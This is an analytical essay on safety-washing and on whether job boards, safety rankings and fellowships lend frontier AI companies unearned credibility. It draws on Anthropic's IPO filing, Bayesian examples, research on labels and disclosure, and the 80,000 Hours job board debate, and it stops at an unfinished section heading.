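# Do Job Listings, Safety Rankings and Fellowships Lend AI Companies Unearned Credibility?

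## Safety-washing, endorsements and what companies gain from a safety reputation

Safety-washing means making a company look more careful about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) than it is. The term comes from "greenwashing", making a firm or product look better for the environment than it is. Critics apply the term mostly to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Leaders of these companies have warned that AI could do enormous harm, and they compete to sell it. Most employees, customers, investors and lawmakers cannot check how careful these companies are.

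A company can make itself look careful through its own claims, but outsiders can also help, even if they think poorly of it. Nonprofits concerned with AI safety list jobs at frontier AI companies, grade the companies' safety practices, and train researchers who go on to work there. Onlookers may conclude that the people who worry most about AI approve of these companies. Some critics suspect that this gives the companies a better reputation than their conduct warrants.

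### Where the word comes from

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with examples of greenwashing, which can mislead people without a false statement. Chevron, the oil company, owns two acres of a butterfly preserve in southern California. It spends little on upkeep but has spent many millions on television advertisements about the preserve, publicizing a real but tiny effort out of all proportion. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels are presenting a way to save money as conservation, though the post grants that the signs probably do a little good and that some of the people who put them up mean it. Another type is suggestive packaging, such as a drawing of a rustic farm on an egg carton that lets shoppers infer decent conditions nobody has promised them.

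The post then predicted the same for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. The post's example was a start-up that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post's term for this was older, and one commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

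A similar post appeared in January 2023 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them rank AI among the gravest risks. The post listed some forms safety-washing might take. A company could pick whichever approach to safety suits it, use "safety" to mean making chatbots inoffensive, or set up a safety team and show it to journalists while giving it little power.

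Writers then extended the term "safety-washing" to governments. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, applied it to that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and to the legitimacy that world leaders had lent the event. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft about the later summit in Paris, suggests that officials and companies safety-wash because AI safety has enough social weight that they voice support for it, but not enough to make them do more.

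Machine-learning researchers gave the word a narrower meaning. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper that shares its main title with the LessWrong post, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training, so a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. By November 2026, the charge had extended to a company's whole brand. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) attacked the "safety" branding of a company about to sell shares to the public.

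Safety-washing is harder to identify than greenwashing because a factory's emissions can be measured, while experts do not agree on what a safe AI company would do. This makes it easy to accuse anyone whose approach to safety one dislikes of safety-washing. *Unearned credit* is easier to assess. It is the gap between what an audience believes about a company after an endorsement and what the endorser's criteria justify believing. Finding that gap requires knowing what the endorser looked at and what people concluded from the endorsement, but not whether the company is safe.

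### Credit that comes from outsiders

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a clear case of a company making claims about itself. It assesses Anthropic's progress toward its charter commitment to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that the progress is significant, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." She is right, and because readers know who wrote the report, they can discount it accordingly.

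People have less reason to discount the judgment of someone with nothing to sell than a company's claims about itself, so credit from outsiders deserves separate treatment. From here on, an *endorser* is any outside organization whose listing, grade, label or program people may read as approval of a company, whether or not the organization intends it. An *endorsement* is any public act of selection by an endorser that can raise a company's standing. The definition of an endorser is deliberately broad and includes organizations that would object to the term.

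Job boards are one kind of endorsement. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, runs a board that has listed roles at frontier AI companies despite objections from some of its readers. Such a board selects individual vacancies, and a vacancy can be well worth filling even at a company that behaves badly. One could even argue that careless companies need good safety researchers most. But a visitor who sees a company's name on a list of ways to do good may well take it as approval of the company.

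Organizations that rank companies on safety select them, or at least put them in order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) placed Anthropic first of nine companies with a grade of C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both in the same sentence. Readers who remember only the ranking will have a rather different impression of Anthropic than those who remember the grade.

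Training programs select people and don't judge the companies that later hire them. MATS, for example, pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, and some of its alumni take jobs at frontier AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that companies can use the alignment work of the people they hire to market an impression that they care about safety, and so fend off stricter rules. The post calls this "align-washing" but gives no evidence that it has misled any lawmaker.

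Being an outsider is also a matter of degree. A commenter on the draft about the Paris summit pointed out that many influential people in effective altruism have friends at AI companies and a financial stake in them. A stranger who trusts a nonprofit because it seems disinterested may not know about these ties.

### Who is listening, and what their good opinion is worth

A reputation for safety can help a company recruit. Safety-minded researchers were the first people Anthropic had to win over. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. The company's safety reputation was still attracting researchers in 2026, when Jacob Coxon joined because of it, according to The State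 of AI, a small news site that drew on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He resigned that September with a public warning about the company's conduct. We can't tell from his case how many others joined for the same reason, but it shows that the reputation can attract people who know the field well.

Business customers bring in the revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found in Anthropic's amended filing that revenue was about $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, and about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million. At this scale, even a small effect of a safety reputation on buyers would be worth a lot of money. If it accounted for one percent of that quarter's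 sales, for example, it would have been worth about $170 million. The one percent is invented, and the real share could be far higher or close to nothing.

Investors care about a company's safety reputation because its customers do. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats AI misbehavior as an ordinary business risk that can bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and damage to corporate clients' trust. Rolfes adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. The company evidently thinks investors want to hear about it. Nolan reports that Daniela Amodei gave a speech at the Nasdaq about Anthropic's "safety-first" culture hours before its shares began trading there in November 2026. The company was valued at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and has since slipped closer to $1 trillion, but nobody can say how much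 its safety culture contributed to either figure.

Policymakers can give a company room to regulate itself, which money does not easily buy. The public matters partly as voters who press those policymakers, and partly as users.

A company may also benefit from seeing itself as committed to safety, whether or not outsiders agree. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to take on the US government. An endorsement from a respected safety organization could strengthen that belief, though Thompson's argument does not depend on it.

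### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a Form S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the US public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, mentions safety on its cover. Anthropic describes itself there as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It calls this structure "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility."

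The more telling passages are in the S-1's risk factors, where a company sets out what could go wrong. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. One concerns a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating the company a national security risk. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. It ties that harm directly to its sales to businesses, saying customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

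But the harm in this case would come from *taking* a stand that the company presents as responsible. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights another warning of the same kind, that the company's position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". So Anthropic has told its investors that its safety-focused positioning can harm it, at least in its relations with the government in power.

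The State of AI points out that for years Anthropic could talk about catastrophe at little risk to itself, as a way to stand out from competitors, whereas in a prospectus it is legally liable for what it tells potential investors. That is a reason to think management takes the listed dangers seriously, but not that the dangers are large. Lawyers have a strong incentive to list anything that might conceivably happen, because a company that disclosed a risk is better placed if investors sue later. A risk factor describes a possible loss without stating its odds or size, and it does not measure what a safety reputation is worth in a normal year.

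Some reporters marveled at the filing's talk of extinction, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal firm. If he is right, only part of the safety message suits shareholders. They like to hear that the product is dependable, but they may be less keen to hear that the company would give up profits for safety.

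### The case that safety talk does not pay

Some evidence suggests that buyers care more about price than about a safety reputation. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thinks some freely available models are just as good. Customers who would leave over price were perhaps never paying much for the reputation. But the article also reports, using data from the payments company Ramp, that in April 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, so high prices had not kept buyers away up to then.

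In August 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) made the bolder claim that talk of safety does active damage. It compared Anthropic's chief executive with the airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, carriers followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the disaster convinced the whole industry to drop the word. Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. One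 of its television advertisements opened on a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted.

Polling gives her some support. The research firm Generation Lab, working with CNBC, asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports that the figure was 69 percent for Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company that Amodei left over safety. Any reputation Anthropic has for caution either had not reached these respondents or had not persuaded most of them to trust Amodei.

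Neither the poll nor the analogy settles the matter, though. A single poll cannot show what people would have thought of Amodei had he kept quiet, and some respondents may not have known who he was. Airline passengers can assume that a regulator has inspected every carrier, so an airline that boasts of its safety gains little and reminds people that planes can crash. A firm choosing an AI supplier has much less to rely on. Gioino concedes that the warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. She suggests that these people would have trusted Anthropic anyway, but gives no evidence. They are the people who take the jobs, sign the contracts and buy the shares, so a safety reputation can be very valuable to a company even if it has little effect on everyone else.

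### What would have to be true

Suppose, then, that a safety reputation has some value with some audiences. Whether endorsers hand it out too freely comes down to three questions.

An endorsement may not change beliefs, because people may scroll past the job listing, never hear of the ranking, or have already made up their minds.

A job listing lends a company unearned credibility when it changes beliefs more than the facts justify. A graduate might think there is a 40 percent chance that a company would delay a product over a safety concern, then raise her estimate to 60 percent after seeing the company on a careers site she trusts. If the site's staff listed the job because a capable person could do good in it, and never looked at how the company decides on releases, the listing gave her almost no reason to raise her estimate, and nearly all of the 20-point increase is unearned. If the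 staff had examined those decisions closely and liked what they found, the same increase might be fair.

An endorsement may also affect what companies do. A ranking that rates a company slightly too highly could still be worth having if the company improves its practices to keep its place. But the ranking could also weaken the company's incentive to improve by rewarding it before it has done the work.

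## How a listing or label changes what people believe

When the graduate raised her estimate from 40 to 60 percent, she was guessing how hard it is for a company to get onto the careers site. Most people who read an endorsement make a guess like this, usually without noticing. The endorser judges a company against some criteria and publishes a mark, such as a name on a list, a letter grade or a logo. The reader sees the mark but seldom the criteria, so she guesses what they were and changes her opinion of the company accordingly. Her opinion will be wrong if the guess is wrong, even if she reasons flawlessly from it.

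### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 AI companies and 20 of them are careful (all figures in this example are invented). An endorser lists 90 percent of the careful companies, which makes 18, and 60 percent of the careless ones, which makes 48, for a total of 66. Someone who knows only that a company is on the list should be about 27 percent confident that it is careful, because 18 is about 27 percent of 66. Without the list she would have said 20 percent, so the listing should raise her confidence by only about 7 percentage points.

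A different reader might think the endorser is far pickier and lets in only 10 percent of careless companies. She would expect the list to have the same 18 careful companies but just 8 careless ones, so she would be 69 percent confident (18 out of 26) that a listed company is careful. The real list justifies only 27 percent confidence. The 42-point gap is unearned credit, and it arises even though nobody lied to her and her arithmetic is correct.

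The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(careful | listed) = P(listed | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(listed)

For the real list, the probability that a listed company is careful is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.66, or 0.27. The result depends on how much likelier a careful company is to be listed than a careless one. It is 1.5 times as likely on the real list and nine times as likely on the list the reader imagines. If a list accepted careful and careless companies at the same rate, a listing would be no evidence of care, and any confidence it added would be unearned. A job board that judges only the vacancies may come close to this.

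The endorser can shrink the gap by correcting the reader's guess or by changing the list:

| What changes | Justified confidence | Reader's confidence | Unearned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 69% | 42 points |
| Reader guesses that 30% of careless companies get in | 27% | 43% | 16 points |
| Reader learns the true figure, 60% | 27% | 27% | None |
| List admits only 20% of careless companies | 53% | 69% | 16 points |
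| List admits 10% of careless companies, but only 60% of careful ones | 60% | 69% | 9 points |

Publishing the criteria lowers the reader's confidence in listed companies to the level the list justifies, while stricter criteria justify more of the confidence she already has. The last row accounts for the careful companies that would probably fail to meet stricter criteria.

People can also give a listing too little credit. A cynic who assumes that the list accepts every company keeps their estimate at 20 percent, which is 7 points too low for the listed companies.

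### Why a pass hides more than a grade

Suppose the endorser graded the 66 companies instead of just listing them. It gives an A to 16 companies, of which 12 are careful, and a C to the other 50, of which 6 are careful. A reader who knows this can be 75 percent confident that a company with an A is careful, but only 12 percent confident that one with a C is, which is less than if she had never heard of the endorser. With the plain list, she would be 27 percent confident in each company, so the companies with a C would much prefer the plain list.

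Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn a firm's quality and then choose how much to reveal. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, explain why this is profitable. Buyers think very badly of a firm without the certificate, so firms will pay a lot for it. The standard is so low that almost all firms can meet it, so buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

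An endorser that does not sell its marks may have a better reason to use a pass mark instead of exact grades, which is that more firms may apply. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) considers a certifier that only wants to inform the public. Applying takes time and trouble, and a mediocre firm will not apply if the grade would reveal that it is mediocre. In the paper's simplest case, firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the burden of applying is equivalent to 0.4 on that scale, exact grades attract only firms with a quality above 0.8, and the public learns little about the rest. A pass mark set at 0.5 attracts the whole top half and cuts the public's error by about half, measured by the average squared difference between a firm's quality and what people think it is. If the burden is only 0.1, exact grades are much more informative than a pass mark.

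This defense of pass/fail marks works only where the certifier needs the firm's cooperation. Camera reviewers can test a camera without asking the manufacturer, and they do publish detailed scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary eco-labels and found that only five gave fine or exact grades, while all five mandatory labels they found did. An organization that judges AI companies on public evidence doesn't need their cooperation either, so it could publish grades. A pass/fail index would not have shown readers that the best of nine AI companies had earned only a C+.

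### When nobody knows the standard

The reader in the worked example was sure of her wrong guess about the criteria, but many readers don't know how demanding a label is. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that these readers have to judge the product and the standard at the same time. A low-emission label on a small hybrid suggests the car is clean, but the same label on a large sports utility vehicle may suggest the label is easy to get. They call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not want to join a club with standards low enough to admit him.

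In their basic example, quality and the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a buyer starts by expecting 0.5 for both. Seeing the label raises her estimate of quality to 0.75 on average if she knows the standard, but only to 0.67 if she doesn't, because she then also lowers her estimate of the standard to 0.33. Knowing who has the label halves her average squared error in estimating quality if she knows the standard, but cuts it by only a third if she doesn't.

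In the model, confusion about standards makes buyers suspicious, and a firm with a bad reputation gains little from a label. The young Americans who told pollsters that they did not trust the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI might well trust a list less for including those companies. This seems to weaken the case that endorsements give companies too much credit, but the model's buyers, though uncertain about standards, are right about them on average. Companies get unearned credit when readers tend to think the standard is higher than it is, and a model can't show whether they do. People who trust the endorser and know little about the company are the most likely to make this mistake.

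Readers could correct their beliefs about an endorser by counting the companies on its list. The reader who assumed the endorser was picky should have expected 26 companies, so finding 66 should make her question that assumption. Harbaugh and colleagues show that when there is one label and every firm that qualifies takes it, the share of firms with the label becomes a good guide to how strict the label is. That requires many firms, though, and there are only a handful of frontier AI companies.

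As the number of labels grows, each one becomes less informative, until it means almost nothing. Buyers who cannot tell the hard labels from the easy ones can conclude only that a labeled firm has met the easiest standard. One directory listed 363 eco-labels, including two similar-looking marks for forest products, FSC, which an environmental group controlled, and SFI, which a group with industry backing controlled. An AI company might likewise appear on a job board, in a safety index and among the employers of a fellowship's alumni. A cautious reader who did not know how these differ would give little weight to any of them, but a less cautious one might count them as three endorsements.

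Readers may also judge a company by the other names on a list. Harbaugh and colleagues find that a firm with a good reputation can "legitimize" a label for other firms, while a firm with a bad one can spoil it. In their model, disreputable firms therefore seek the labels that reputable firms use, and reputable firms try to avoid sharing labels with them. AI companies generally do not choose whether a job board lists them, so they are less able to act this way. Readers can still judge them by the companies listed alongside them, however, and an obscure company may gain some credibility from appearing next to one that readers respect.

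### The halo effect

All of these mistakes concern the criteria. People also let the good impression from a mark raise their judgment of unrelated qualities, which is called the halo effect.

The word "organic" describes how a food was produced and has no bearing on its calories. Yet participants in Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), *The “organic” path to obesity?*, judged organic cookies to be lower in calories than conventional ones and thought people could eat them more often, even when the nutrition label gave the same calorie content for both. The effect was stronger among people with pro-environmental views.

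*The “Fair Trade” Effect* reports similar experiments on how a company treats people. Participants judged chocolate to be lower in calories when the researchers described it as fair trade. In a second study, some participants read that the company gave its workers excellent wages and health care, while others read that it paid poorly and provided no health care. At least some kinds of participants thought the chocolate had fewer calories when the company treated its workers well.

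If people can connect wages with calories, they can surely connect a good safety job with a cautious company, which is a much more natural link. This limits what publishing the criteria can achieve, because a reader may know that a job board assessed only one vacancy and still come away with a higher opinion of how the company decides when to release a model.

Still, people choose cookies in seconds and may take months to choose an employer, so a halo effect found with snacks could fade when people think for longer. There is also less laboratory evidence for the effect than its reputation suggests. *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior*, a systematic review, calls the halo effect the most robustly documented bias in the eco-label literature, but notes that most of the articles it covered discussed the effect without testing it experimentally. Field studies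 of shoppers and investors are better evidence of what people do when they spend real money.

### Whether a disclaimer corrects the impression

An endorser worried about giving a false impression can attach a warning, as 80,000 Hours does with notes on its job cards. The endorser might state that a listing is not an endorsement, or disclose that its staff have ties to the company. Researchers have done far more experiments on disclosing ties than on disclaiming endorsement.

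*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known study. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made some of them estimators, who guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high. Estimators in only one of these two groups saw a note, in large bold type under the advice, explaining how the adviser was paid.

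The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16, so disclosure made the advice worse. Cain and his coauthors say advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice, and may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

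The estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, though a difference of that size could have been chance. But the advice had gone up by $4, so the warning left them worse off, with their average error rising from $5.14 to $6.69.

The coin jars posed a problem, as Cain acknowledges, because people tended to underestimate what was in them. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. A second experiment, with 261 people, used Pittsburgh house sale prices, which participants judged fairly well. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

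Sunita Sah, who studies how people give and take advice, later repeated the main experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and again found that advice was more biased after disclosure. But she found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, and noted that the original study had not found much either. There is therefore good evidence that disclosure can make advisers behave worse, but weaker evidence that it leaves their audience worse off. There is also little reason to think that it protects the audience much better.

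Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can increase or reduce advisers' bias, because it reminds them of whether the norm in their setting is to put clients or advisers first. Nonprofit staff who believe they work for their readers might therefore become more scrupulous after disclosing their organization's ties to a company. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less hopeful. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Few endorsers of AI companies are deliberately lying. If their judgment is skewed, it is more likely because they like the people they are judging, and readers will find that harder to adjust for.

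A plain "this is not an endorsement" involves no adviser who can respond by exaggerating, so the only question is whether readers can set aside an impression when they have reason to. An experiment by Cain and Moore comes closer to testing this. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, with a chance at $100 prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, or down. Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to sway them in either direction. The suggestions pulled the students' answers strongly toward them, and the type of warning made no significant difference. A blunt warning worked no better than a vague one, but every student got some kind of warning, so the experiment cannot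 show how either compares with no warning.

Teaching people what labels mean might work better than warning them. Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto (2021), in *Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products*, tested this with 412 business students in Spain. About half heard a 15-minute talk on organic farming, certification and kinds of labels. Two weeks later, all the students rated bananas with two official European Union marks. One was the organic logo, and the other, which has no ecological meaning, certifies that a product comes from a particular region and owes its quality to it.

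Students who had heard the talk rated the organic logo's credibility at 3.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.22 among the others, and they also gave the bananas with that logo higher environmental ratings. The talk should also have corrected students' overly high environmental ratings of bananas with the regional mark, but it did not significantly lower them. It did slightly lower students' expectations of the fruit's quality. Whether or not they had heard the talk, students who found the regional mark more credible also tended to think the bananas were greener. The study had no unlabeled bananas for comparison, and one short talk two weeks earlier is a weak treatment. An AI safety organization that explains its criteria once, on a page that few people visit, does even less than that talk to inform people.

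### Whether informed people are fooled

One could object that this applies to inattentive people, and that the people who matter most to AI companies pay close attention. Researchers choosing an employer can ask friends who work there. A business about to spend $10 million on AI will look at more than a list of jobs. Harbaugh and colleagues similarly think their model suits consumer products better than raw materials, because industrial buyers have strong incentives to find out exactly what a standard means.

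People who misread the list are also misled less if they already know the company. Suppose someone has seen enough of a company to put the chance that it is careful at 2 percent, and then makes the same mistake about the endorser as the reader in the worked example. Her estimate rises to 16 percent when it should rise only to 3 percent, an error of 13 points, compared with 42 for the reader who started at 20 percent.

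Expertise doesn't fully protect people from these effects, though. Cain cites an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which changing a house's listing price had a large effect on professional real estate agents' appraisals, which are supposed to depend on location, size and condition. The organic halo was also stronger among people who cared about the environment. People who care about a cause are often well informed about it, but not always. Many readers of an AI safety job board are young people who care a great deal but don't yet know much about the companies. The objection is probably right about insiders and large customers, but it is much less convincing about newcomers to the field.

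Some critics reply that an endorsement can help a company even when it fools nobody. If a company's name keeps appearing where safety-minded people look for work, they come to see it as part of their community, whatever they think of its conduct. A researcher might know exactly how lax the list is and put the chance that a listed company is careful at 27 percent, but assume that her friends have not looked into the list and put the chance at 69 percent. She can then expect them to congratulate her if she takes a job there. If all her friends reason the same way about each other, the company is respectable in a circle where no one privately thinks much of it. It has gained legitimacy but no unearned credit in the strict sense, because nobody is wrong about how careful it is.

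The nearest evidence on this comes from *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), since none of the experiments on food labels or coin jars tests it. In four experiments, three of them using medical scenarios, people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. But disclosure could also pressure them to follow the advice they now trusted less, because they worried that turning it down would look like an accusation. A visitor to a website doesn't feel this pressure, because there is nobody to offend. But in a small field where the people who run the job boards, the fellowships and the company safety teams often know one another, someone who publicly calls a listed company reckless is also criticizing the judgment of people she may have to work with.

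## Job boards that list roles at AI companies

Since at least 2023, 80,000 Hours has had to defend listing jobs at frontier AI companies. It reports that more than a million people visit its website each year and that thousands have changed careers because of its work.

### How the board chooses jobs

The board lists only vacancies that employers have already advertised elsewhere. Staff regularly check the careers pages of organizations they know and take suggestions from colleagues, outside experts and the public. According to the 80,000 Hours FAQ, a role can qualify by letting someone work on a problem the nonprofit considers especially pressing, or by giving them "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and credentials to work on one later. Staff normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they know both the organization and the type of role. Otherwise they take longer and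 sometimes ask an expert.

In a minute, a job board's staff can read a job title and skim the duties, but they can't find out whether the team has enough computing power or whether its manager can delay a product. For a familiar employer such as Anthropic, they therefore have to rely mostly on what they already think of the company and its teams, and a mistake in that view will affect one vacancy after another.

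80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that when it lists a job, "we endorse the role, not the organisation". It may dislike an employer's mission and think poorly of the employer's other vacancies. It may even list a job at an organization it considers harmful, if the job itself does little harm and offers a chance to do good, improve the organization or learn something useful.

In mid-November 2026, the 80,000 Hours directory of employers showed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three highest counts it published. According to the directory, the board lists only safety, policy and security roles at these companies. xAI and Meta did not appear. The number of openings depends heavily on how fast a company is growing, though a visitor could easily take Anthropic's 39 as a sign of how much it cares about safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment,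 had five.

The directory also described the three companies in identical words, as frontier AI firms "with teams working on alignment, policy, and security". Visitors had to open a company's individual page to find the board's opinion of it. As of November 24, 2026, 80,000 Hours warned on its *Anthropic* page that the frontier companies were "gambling with our future" by speeding toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. It told readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they had a confident case for the job's impact and had tested that case on other people.

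80,000 Hours' earlier pages were milder. In March 2026, its *OpenAI* page expressed concern about the company's safety record and said the job board did "not recommend almost any roles" there, but that safety and security work could matter a great deal if OpenAI built human-level AI. In December 2025, its *Google DeepMind* page said only that the board did not necessarily recommend the company's other positions. Because the pages date from different months, the differences between them may reflect growing alarm about the whole industry more than a ranking of the three companies.

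### How the board came to warn about the companies it lists

In May 2023, Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training program called AI Safety Camp, emailed staff at 80,000 Hours to complain that their job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading of AI safety. As he recounted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, some of these positions looked to him like lobbying or engineering support. He objected that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' past behavior, and that its short description of Anthropic made the company sound more careful than it was. 80,000 Hours told visitors at the top of the page that it had handpicked the jobs to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems. Ellen guessed that at least half of the visitors knew little of the companies' history.

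Staff referred him to their published articles and took down one listing. He made the complaint public in February 2024, and they took down one more. Benjamin Hilton had written the nonprofit's original article on the subject, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (2023), in which he warned of substantial harm in some cases but also said that many roles could do a lot to reduce risk. He replied to the complaint that a job at an AI lab could be the best career step for some readers, *even outside safety*, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. The two sides therefore disagreed about more than wording.

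OpenAI then made the favorable view much harder to hold. In spring 2024, several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, resigned over a lack of support. The company had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver. It dissolved the team after the resignations. The public also learned that OpenAI had financially pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

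That July, Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board altogether. He leaned toward removing Anthropic too but thought the case was less clear. Arnold accepted that some people might do good inside OpenAI, but he thought this took unusual skill and a good knowledge of the company's internal politics, and that a public job board would mostly send people who had neither. He also wanted OpenAI to be able to regain good standing, but only by making sacrifices that a company merely seeking goodwill would be unlikely to make. His example was the chief executive, Sam Altman, actually leaving, which he admitted was unrealistic.

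Conor Barnes, who ran the board, agreed with much of the criticism. He too found OpenAI manipulative and no longer trusted it to put safety first. But he said the board was not meant to endorse organizations, and that good people should still fill certain jobs at OpenAI. About a month earlier, he had removed OpenAI roles less connected to safety, leaving only those in information security and direct safety work. Job cards for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already carried a note linking to the article on working at AI companies.

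Commenters checked these notes line by line. In the notes on OpenAI, Barnes had written that the company was in the news over its safety work. One reader thought this made a mass departure of safety staff sound like good publicity. Barnes conceded that he had rushed the line and neglected to update it, and he soon reworded the notes.

80,000 Hours substantially revised its article the next month. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says "some roles" where the original said "many". It still recommends technical safety research, some governance work, information security and jobs designing a company's safety policies. It advises against most other jobs, from building more powerful models to sales and human resources, unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company's leadership and structure. Barnes later said the board's policy was not to post roles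 that advance model capabilities at frontier companies.

Since 2023, the board has moved most of the way toward its critics' position, but it still lists the companies. In July 2026, its manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He had concluded that AI could transform the world within five years and that experienced people would do more good working on that. Junior jobs in those fields would stay, largely because people could learn skills there and bring them to AI later.

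He did not expect to lose much of the audience. Since the nonprofit first shifted toward AI in 2025, about 88 percent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4 percent on a balance of the two, and 8 percent only or mostly on other roles. These figures include jobs at nonprofits and governments as well as companies, so they do not measure how many people the board sends to Anthropic or OpenAI. The change may still make the remaining jobs look better, because a board that turns away senior jobs at good charities for falling below its bar looks very selective.

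### Who applies because of a listing

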